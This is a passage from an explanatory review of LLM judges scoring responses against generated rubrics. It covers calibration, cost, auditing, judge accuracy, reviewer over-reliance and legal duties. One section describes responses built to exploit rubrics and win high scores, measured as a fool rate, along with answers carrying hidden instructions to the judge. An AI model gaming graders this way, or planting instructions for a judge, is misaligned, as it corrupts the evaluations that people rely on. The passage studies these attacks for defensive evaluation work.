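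Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed 35% of the criteria, including any that every model passed or every model failed, and the judges agreed on all 16 ranks. They chose these criteria partly based on the same judges' verdicts on the same models, so the earlier figure of 14 is a fairer estimate of the effect of itemising.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that the ranking is right, and Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not compare the ranking with human judgements. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three sample responses, one of them its own, and then came first with all three judges. It may be the best model, and two of the holistic judges also ranked it first. But if the rubric favoured GPT-5.2, all three judges would have had the same bias and still agreed.

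Judges can share errors even when people wrote the criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. On the most confident mistakes of one decision model, Jev, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Splitting a judgement into criteria evidently doesn't make judges' errors independent.

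### Calibration to human scores

A judge may rank essays well but use the scale differently from human graders, for example by scoring every essay one point too low. Calibration corrects this using a sample of texts that people have already scored. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the RULERS paper, calibrates in two steps with 200 such texts.

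They first fit a regression that predicts the human score from the judge's scores on each trait, such as organisation or use of evidence, and a few other signals. This gives each text a predicted score, z. They then replace z with the human score at the same position in the sample:

final score = F_human⁻¹(F_judge(z))

F_judge(z) is the share of predicted scores in the sample that are at or below z. An essay whose z is at the 70th percentile receives the human score at the 70th percentile, rounded to the scale.

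RULERS agreed with human scores better than a holistic judge did in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four judge models. The holistic judge had the same human rubric but no calibration, so this wasn't a fair test of itemised verdicts. Hong and colleagues therefore gave the holistic scores the same calibration, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The figures are weighted kappas:

| Dataset | Holistic | Holistic, calibrated | RULERS |
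|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Texts written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Calibrating the holistic judge closed about a third of its gap with RULERS on the two essay datasets and slightly more than half on the other two datasets. The remaining advantage of RULERS clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty only on the essays. On summaries, the calibrated holistic judge beat RULERS when there were fewer human scores to learn from, by 0.37 to 0.34 with 100 examples and 0.36 to 0.28 with 50.

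Even this control favours itemised scores in one respect. RULERS gives the regression several trait scores, so it can learn how much each one mattered to the human graders. The holistic judge gives it only one score, so it can do little more than stretch or shift the scale. Part of this benefit of itemising therefore comes from the human scores rather than from better verdicts. Nagl objects that fitting the weights to human scores also changes the standard, and that the examiner should review the change and decide whether to adopt it.

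The method is also hard to apply to a rubric written for a single case. Every student essay has a score for organisation, so the regression can estimate how much organisation counts. The tenant's C1 is a word limit, but another user's C1 might be a list of ingredients, so a regression across users can't estimate a meaningful weight for C1. A housing charity could calibrate the criteria it locks for every letter. It could also calibrate the total, but only by assuming that meeting four criteria out of five means much the same under every rubric.

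### Which results apply to generated rubrics

The comparisons differ in who wrote the standard, which part of the judgement was itemised and what help the judge or rubric writer had:

| Comparison | Source of the standard | What the evaluators varied | Help beyond the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A reference answer | Whether the judge listed claims, and from which text | The reference, in every condition |
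| Yang and colleagues | Legal experts | Pairs without a rubric, or itemised scores with one | The experts' rubric, for the scores only |
| Cope and colleagues | The professor | Rubric or none, and one grade or several | The professor's rubric |
| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | A language model | One score, or a verdict per criterion | Sample responses, for the rubric writer |
| Hong and colleagues | People, with a model compiling the checklist | One score, or a checklist with quotes | Human scores for calibration |

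None of these studies compares a holistic judge with a rubric that a model wrote from the disclosed context alone. Prosa is closest, because a model wrote new criteria for each conversation, but that model was also given responses. The gains Cope and colleagues found are the least transferable, because they depended on a standard supplied by the person whose grades the judge was meant to match.

Zhang's result partly applies here. When the tenant's message lists what the letter must contain, it serves as the reference, and checking the letter against C1 to C5 splits that standard into parts. This is a reason to prefer a rubric over a claim-by-claim check of the letter. The result is weaker evidence for requests that leave most of the standard unstated, such as a question about a drug dose.

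The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which judges did worse with a rubric written from the request alone than with no rubric. That test used difficult response pairs, and rubric writers may have improved since. But there is still no good evidence that such a rubric makes a judge more accurate than a holistic prompt does, so the better reason to use one is that people can check the judge's verdicts.

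### What each method costs

Itemised verdicts don't have to use many tokens (pieces of text). Hong and colleagues counted the tokens that each method used per judgement with GPT-4o-mini. CheckEval turns criteria into checklist questions but doesn't require verified quotes.

| Dataset | Holistic | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 1,421 | 1,255 | 4,812 |
| Essays by learners of English | 1,048 | 1,071 | 3,592 |
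| Texts written from data | 486 | 752 | 1,869 |
| Summaries | 1,533 | 1,026 | 3,440 |

The checklist used about as many tokens as a holistic score for essays and fewer for summaries. RULERS used two to four times as many tokens as the holistic judge. Quotes account for only some of the extra tokens, because RULERS also requires a summary of each paragraph and a justification of each trait score. In Zhang's experiment, splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than a holistic judgement on ASQA and 63% to 69% more on QAMPARI, where accuracy had almost no room to improve.

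Using a separate call for each criterion multiplies the number of requests, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises by a much smaller factor. Decision models are much cheaper than LLM judges, whether the judges use separate calls or a single call. Jev, a decision model, judged a set of about 5,000 criteria for $0.063, while the three LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev was significantly more accurate than an LLM judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. But decision models return no quotes or rationales, so a reviewer would have only the criterion, the verdict and a probability.

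Whether pairwise comparison saves time depends on the number of responses. Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, while scoring them with a rubric takes n. With three responses, as in the lawyers' case, both methods take three judgements, which is why pairwise comparison saved them so much time. At their median times, comparing every pair would be slower than rubric scoring for six or more responses. An evaluator can skip some pairs, but the ranking then depends more on each remaining judgement.

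Writing the rubric also takes a lot of time. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, took about three hours of expert time, including its rubric. A model can write a rubric in a single call, so generated rubrics save the most expert time when each request is new and only a few responses will be scored with its rubric.

### Combining a rubric with an overall judgement

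The exam rubric that Nagl recommends ties every point to a step of the expected solution. Nagl also describes an optional hybrid in which most points come from such steps and a small share, capped at perhaps a tenth, is for overall quality. The grader must name what these points reward and give a written reason for awarding them. Nagl rejects a free pool of points for general impression because nobody could check how the grader used it.

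For the tenant's letters, the rule could be:

score = 0.9 × share of criteria met + 0.1 × overall mark

The overall mark runs from 0 to 1 and adds up to 10 percentage points to the score. Response C meets every criterion, but the judge could give it 0 for overall quality and write, "The request for a repair is buried in a sentence about the weather." Its score would then be 90% instead of 100%. Each of the five criteria is worth 18 percentage points, so a high overall mark could not make up for a missed criterion.

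The overall mark would still decide close cases. Responses A and B both score 72% on the rubric, so the judge's overall preference would decide between them. The trade-off between the threat and the extra words would again be unstated, unless the written reason addressed it. It would help to bar the judge from using the overall mark to reward or penalise anything the rubric already covers, and A and B would then tie if they differed only on C1 and C3. Nagl notes that hybrids like this still need testing.

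*JudgmentBench* raises the possibility of using the rubric to guide a comparison instead of to produce a score. A judge could compare the two letters on each criterion, quote both and then choose. The law-exam results give little reason to expect this to be more accurate, since using the rubric to compare scripts didn't help there, but according to Nagl, nobody has tested comparisons in which the judge gives a reason for each criterion. Asking judges for more lists doesn't always help either. In Zhang's experiment, judges that split both the answer and the reference did worse on ASQA than judges that split only the reference, and used about a third more tokens.

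The evaluator could also use the holistic judgement to find mistakes and leave it out of the score. One judge would apply the rubric, another would rank the letters without seeing the rubric, and a person would read any letter that the two placed far apart. Nagl describes a similar check on the US law exams, where a review of the largest differences between professor and model found errors by both. Response C would probably rank near the top under the rubric and much lower in the holistic ranking. The person who read it could then write a new version of the rubric with a criterion for how prominent the request is.

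## What an auditor can check, and what audits have found

Suppose the housing charity gives an outside auditor the record of Response A's score. The record contains the five criteria with their source quotes, the response quotes, the verdicts and the rationales. The score is 80% because the judge read C3 strictly and returned "not met".

The auditor can confirm some parts of this record in seconds and others only by reading the letter. The record doesn't contain the answers to some questions.

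| The auditor's question | What code can do | What a person must do | What the record can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each criterion come from the disclosed context? | Find the source quote in the tenant's message | Decide whether the quote supports the criterion | Whether the rubric writer also saw the rent file, unless the log includes its prompt |
| Does each response quote exist? | Find it in the letter | Look at any failed checks | Whether the judge left out a more important passage |
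| Does the passage satisfy the criterion? | Count the words for C1 | Read the passage in context for C2 to C5 | What caused the verdict |
| Does the score follow from the verdicts? | Recalculate it | Decide whether the weights are reasonable | Which trade-offs the tenant would accept |
| Is a criterion missing? | Nothing | List the requirements independently | What the tenant wanted but didn't write |

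The third question takes the most care, because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason or leave the real cause out of its rationale. An auditor can't see a cause the judge leaves out, but can mark the verdict and the stated reason separately. Human reviewers do this in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges on answers based on supplied passages. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores a judge's findings by the reason given, because "a flag for the wrong reason is easy to obtain".

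An LLM judge and people can give similar scores for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 50 people and an LLM judge scored chatbot conversations and selected the good and bad behaviours they had seen. Their scores were often similar, but the judge selected only 63% of the good behaviours that most people had selected.

### Finding a missing criterion

The record does not show requirements the rubric writer never considered. To look for them, the auditor can list the requirements in the tenant's message before opening the rubric, but two careful lists will differ anyway. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators wrote rubrics for the same business questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by an average of 3.6. A difference between the auditor's list and the rubric is a reason to look closer, but it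 does not prove an omission.

An auditor can also test a rubric on answers whose scores should be obvious. Nagl recommends checking that the rubric scores both an empty answer and a copy of the question near zero before anyone uses it on real answers.

The tenant's rubric fails this test. A blank page is under 120 words and contains no threat, so it meets C1 and C3 and scores 40%. A response that repeats the tenant's message also gives the date the heating failed, and a literal-minded judge may decide that it asks for a repair by Friday. It would then score 80%, the same as Response A. The rubric needs another criterion, "Is a letter to the landlord that the tenant can send", and checking quotes would not have revealed that it was missing.

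Nagl also suggests making controlled changes to a real answer. Padding shouldn't raise the score, paraphrasing shouldn't change it, and removing a decisive part should lower it. For Response A, an auditor could delete the request for a repair by Friday and check whether the judge changes C2 to "not met". This test requires access to the judge as well as the record.

### What the log must contain

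An auditor who wasn't present at the scoring needs a log with at least:

- the complete prompts for the rubric writer and the judge, which show what each could see
- the rubric version and the time it was fixed, which show whether it existed before the letter
- the exact version and settings of both models
- the raw output, including failed quotes, retries and discarded runs
- the code that checked the quotes and calculated the score

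Discarded runs matter because C3 is borderline. An evaluator could rerun the judge until it returned "met" and save only that result, and the saved record would look normal. To guard against later edits to the rubric, the evaluator could give a third party the rubric's hash before scoring begins.

People may also change the judge's verdicts. Nagl recommends keeping the original verdict and recording the reason for each change, including whether the change corrected how the judge applied a criterion, revised the rubric or made an exception for one case. If a housing adviser changes C3 to "met", an auditor should be able to tell whether the adviser read the closing sentence differently or decided that veiled threats are acceptable. Deciding that veiled threats are acceptable would affect every letter scored with that rubric.

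Repeated runs can show which verdicts are unstable. If ten runs split evenly on C3, for example, the auditor would know to read that verdict first. Google's guidance recommends scoring the same output several times and treating large swings as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The guidance also recommends comparing the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure, and running at least two different models.

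### How often judges are right about one criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 instances. Each instance contains an AI system's output, one criterion and a human label that records whether the output meets the criterion. Research reports account for 1,615 instances, and records of coding agents at work account for the other 843. The coding records average about 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for the reports. Two groups of people independently labelled every instance and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), then resolved their disagreements on the rest.

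The measure is balanced accuracy, which prevents a judge from doing well simply by giving the more common verdict:

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria judged "met" + share of unmet criteria judged "not met") / 2

A judge that guesses gets 50%. Peng and colleagues calculated this for each type of criterion and averaged the results:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
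| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges did about as well as people, but small error rates add up over a whole rubric. If a judge were right 94.7% of the time and its errors were independent, all five verdicts in a record like the tenant's would be right in 0.947⁵ = 76% of cases, so about one record in four would contain a mistake. At 89.4% accuracy, more than four in ten would.

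Rubrics written by a model may be harder to apply than those in RuVerBench. People wrote the RuVerBench criteria, and Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They would probably have removed C5, since whether a tone "suits" a letter is partly a matter of taste.

Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts of leading models and found two main types of error. The judge either accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion or added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain. For C2, the first error would be accepting a letter that asks for a repair but gives no deadline, and the second would be rejecting a letter because it gives no time of day. Both errors are easy to spot when the criterion and the quote from the response are side by side.

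They also tested some common ways of running a judge on a fifth of the benchmark. Putting four or five criteria in one call made every tested model less accurate on coding records, often by more than ten percentage points, but had small and mixed effects on reports. Taking a majority vote over several runs helped, with most of the gain from the first three to five votes, but voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

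### Which verdicts to check first

An auditor who can't read every verdict has to choose a sample. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, offers some guidance. Annotators graded a sample of criteria without seeing the verdicts of its judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, and reached a consensus on 278. The judge agreed with 89.9% of these (kappa 0.75):

| | People: met | People: not met |
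|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 186 | 12 |
| Judge: not met | 16 | 64 |

People confirmed 94% of the judge's "met" verdicts but only 80% of its "not met" ones (the table's rows). The judge wrongly passed 16% of the unmet criteria but wrongly failed only 8% of the met ones (the columns). Its "not met" verdicts were still less reliable because most of the criteria had been met. An auditor sees only the verdicts, so the rows are more useful for choosing a sample.

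People confirmed only 10 of the judge's 17 "not met" verdicts on safety criteria. That is a very small sample, but C3 is a similar criterion, so its "not met" verdict is worth rechecking.

Whether judges are too lenient or too strict varies by judge and task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three older judges agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria that the experts marked as failed, but on only 22% to 49% of those that the experts marked as satisfied. An auditor should therefore sample both "satisfied" and "failed" verdicts before deciding which to concentrate on.

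Evidence is mixed on whether to use a second judge to choose the sample. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records, which supports using one. However, Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated most of the decision models' confident mistakes.

The difference probably comes from which errors each group studied. Peng and colleagues counted all the errors of three strong judges, including random ones. Rao and Callison-Burch selected errors made with high confidence, and they suggest that the wording of the criterion points clearly to one answer in these cases, so every judge gives that answer even when the label differs. A second judge should therefore catch random errors but not those caused by a misleading criterion.

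### Whether the verdict depends on the response

A judge's verdict should depend on both the criterion and the response. To test whether the response matters, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained simple classifiers to predict a judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. The classifiers beat chance on both medical and research criteria.

This isn't necessarily a fault. Most chatbots can avoid threatening a landlord, so anyone who reads only C3 could guess "met" and usually be right. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments that held more of the case constant.

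In the first test, a model wrote one response that satisfied a HealthBench criterion and another that violated it. The judge should have given them opposite verdicts, but did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second test, the response stayed the same and a model reversed the meaning of the criterion. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another.

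These results are very poor, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. A similarly small model wrote the reversed responses and criteria, so some of the reversals may have failed, although the researchers checked them by hand. RuVerBench shows that larger judges track responses much better. The experiments are more useful as a test that auditors can repeat. For example, if an auditor adds "Otherwise I will see you in court" to Response B, C3 should change from "met" to "not met". If it doesn't, the judge's record is of little use to the auditor, even if it is neat and its quotes are real.

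Rewording a criterion can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying unclear parts of a rubric, without reference to human labels, increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people. Rewriting C3 as "Does not mention courts, lawyers or legal claims" could have this effect. Every judge would pass Response A, but tenants who read the closing sentence as a threat would still disagree. The same paper cites a study in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics reduced agreement with people.

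### Responses that exploit the rubric

The previous tests use ordinary responses. A developer who trains a chatbot on rubric scores also needs to know whether a bad response can get a high score, because training may find such responses. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured this for rubrics meant for reuse across many requests. Their test has three steps:

1. One model reads a criterion and writes a response designed to score highly while violating the criterion's intent.
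2. A judge scores the response from 0 to 10.
3. A third model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response is an exploit.

The rate of successful attacks is:

fool rate = responses that score at least 7 and are confirmed exploits / all attempts

The researchers made 500 attempts per criterion. The fool rate ranged from 30% to 52% across rubrics from six methods. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to the fool rate. The rubrics with the highest fool rate had an agreement score of 0.56, while those with the lowest had 0.32. Judges can agree on a high score for a bad response if it satisfies the wording of the rubric.

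Roy and colleagues then had a model repair their own rubrics, for example by stating what the judge should not reward or capping the score of responses with a certain fault. This reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement (0.531 to 0.519). A more aggressive repair reduced the fool rate to 29.9% but lowered agreement to 0.488.

The absolute rates are uncertain. Human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model identified, so some attacks counted as successful may have been acceptable responses. But a better attacker might find exploits that this one missed.

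Specific criteria give an attacker a precise target, as Roy and colleagues found with their unrepaired rubrics. A chatbot could meet C2 by adding "Repair by Friday?" after the signature of an otherwise useless letter. A rubric written for one request offers some protection because the chatbot never sees it. But if the rubric writer often produces the same kinds of criteria, training could still teach the chatbot to satisfy them superficially.

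A cruder attack is to include instructions to the judge in the answer. Nagl cites a study in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across graders that used rubrics. Checking the judge's quotes doesn't prevent this, because the quoted passages are still real. An auditor who reads the letter would immediately notice a visible instruction, but one who reads only the quotes might miss it. Testing the judge with known attacks is worthwhile, but it can show only that those attacks fail.

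### What helps people catch a judge's errors

The record is useful only if its readers notice mistakes. Most of the relevant experiments concern fact-checking, where a person decides, with help from an AI system, whether a claim is true. This is similar to reviewing a verdict, since in both tasks the person sees a claim, some evidence and perhaps an explanation.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check difficult claims. Different groups saw different material:

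| Material | Accuracy | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not stated |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate overall as people who read passages, and they took much less time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation over-relied on it and did worse than people who had no help. Some participants said quotes from the passages made the explanation convincing, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. A quote check would remove invented quotes but not real quotes that are irrelevant to the verdict.

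Showing people both the passages and the explanation, or one explanation for each side, reduced over-reliance but did not make them more accurate than showing the passages alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most useful experiment for designing a record. It varied which parts of an AI assistant's output people saw while they checked sentences written by Gemini. The assistant searched the web, selected verbatim quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgement with a confidence score. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, while people working alone were right 69.3% of the time.

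Only one version significantly improved on this. It showed search results and quotes but no reasoning or judgement, and it raised accuracy to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden judgement was right, the quotes raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the quotes did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without help.

Adding the reasoning and judgements raised reviewers' accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when the assistant was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. In a later round, with more practised reviewers, the quotes no longer helped significantly, and the full output with confidence scores made reviewers less accurate.

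For the tenant's record, this suggests showing the reviewer the criterion and the quotes first, and the verdict and rationale only after the reviewer has decided. The benefit may be smaller than in the experiment, because Jain and colleagues' quotes saved people from searching the web, and here the reviewer only has to read a 96-word letter, which takes half a minute. Quotes should help more with a long report.

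### Evidence in favour of explanations

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people could open the evidence behind an AI system's fact-checks. They used it less often when they also had an explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which describes the same study, reports that explanations didn't increase over-reliance and that 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim.

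*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Those who saw the AI's prediction with its explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction. Explanations also helped people recover from wrong predictions, but even with explanations they recovered less than half the time.

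LSAT questions contain everything needed to check an argument, which may be why explanations helped. C3 is similar because the reviewer can compare the rationale with the closing sentence. A rationale about a drug dose would be harder to check without outside knowledge, so I expect reviewers would over-rely on it more.

Even without an explanation, AI help can improve people's accuracy more when the model is right than when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

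### Why approval is weak evidence

Asking reviewers whether they find the record helpful is simple but unreliable, because their opinion can improve when nothing else does. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), two groups of students used the same automatic grader, and the group for which it was more transparent rated it more accurate. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) tested summaries of the rules a judge seemed to follow. People rated these summaries significantly more useful than explanations from a simpler method, but understood the judge only marginally better.

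The business study mentioned earlier shows why this matters for generated rubrics. Its annotators wrote their own rubrics and scores before seeing the automatic ones. Their scores were within ten percentage points of the automatic score in only 40% of cases, and the automatic judge scored 6.4 points higher on average. Yet they rated every generated rubric and 96% of the automatic scores as acceptable or mainly acceptable.

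They may have been right to do so, since two different scores can both be reasonable, and the annotators' own scores were within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time. But people may also accept a plausible score because it is already in front of them, and approval rates don't show which explanation applies.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a small pilot in which 13 teachers reported on rubrics written by AI. Most made minor changes and none made major ones. The rubrics may have been good, or teachers may rarely rewrite a draft once they have one.

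### The experiment that is missing

No experiment appears to have tested whether people catch more errors with rubrics generated from disclosed context. It wouldn't be especially hard to run.

The researchers would collect several hundred requests and responses, with a generated rubric and an LLM judge's verdicts for each. Experts would decide the correct verdicts and list any missing criteria without seeing the judge's output. Reviewers would then assess the responses with one of these:

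- the request and response only
- an overall score as well
- the rubric and verdicts instead of the overall score
- the rubric, verdicts and quotes
- the rubric, verdicts, quotes and rationales

No reviewer should see the same response twice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* gives a small example of this design. In it, 19 students each rated eight answers with a justification and eight without, with the two types mixed to avoid order effects.

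The main results would be the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers corrected, the share of right verdicts that they wrongly changed, the missing criteria they found, and the time they took. Over-reliance would be:

over-reliance = accuracy without the judge's output − accuracy with it, on cases where the judge was wrong

The sample needs many wrong verdicts. Detecting an increase in corrections from 60% to 70% takes about 350 reviews of wrong verdicts in each group, at a 5% significance level and with 80% power. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample would need about 3,500 reviews per group, so the researchers should deliberately include more wrong verdicts. They would need still more reviews because the same person would review several cases. They should also repeat the test with experienced reviewers, since the benefit of quotes disappeared with practice in Jain and colleagues'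 study.

### Legal duties to give reasons

Probably few legal rules apply to Response A's score, because it assesses a chatbot. The law matters more when an LLM judge scores a person's work, such as a law student's exam. Nagl describes three sets of rules that could apply in Germany.

German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, but not to a reason for every point. Examiners may depart from a point scheme, but they must personally read and evaluate each script. If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the examiners must reconsider the grade themselves, and written reasons don't replace that reconsideration.

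The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. So if an examiner simply adopts a model's grade, the decision may still count as automated. In 2025, the court held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

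The EU AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and logging. Universities that use the systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs and inform candidates. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Candidates will also be able to demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

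A verdict and a quote for every criterion give the candidate more detailed reasons than German examination law requires, because they show the basis for each point. They don't meet the separate requirement that a person evaluate the work. How thorough a human review must be under the GDPR is still unsettled, but approving a page of quotes without reading the exam script would be hard to defend.

The log also creates legal duties. Exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data, even when codes replace names, so a university needs rules on who can see them and when to delete them.

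Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before they see the model's grade, because second readers tend to move towards a grade they already know. The law doesn't require this order, but it is a sensible precaution because people in the fact-checking experiments often followed wrong explanations. No one has yet tested whether it would help examiners catch a confidently stated mistake.
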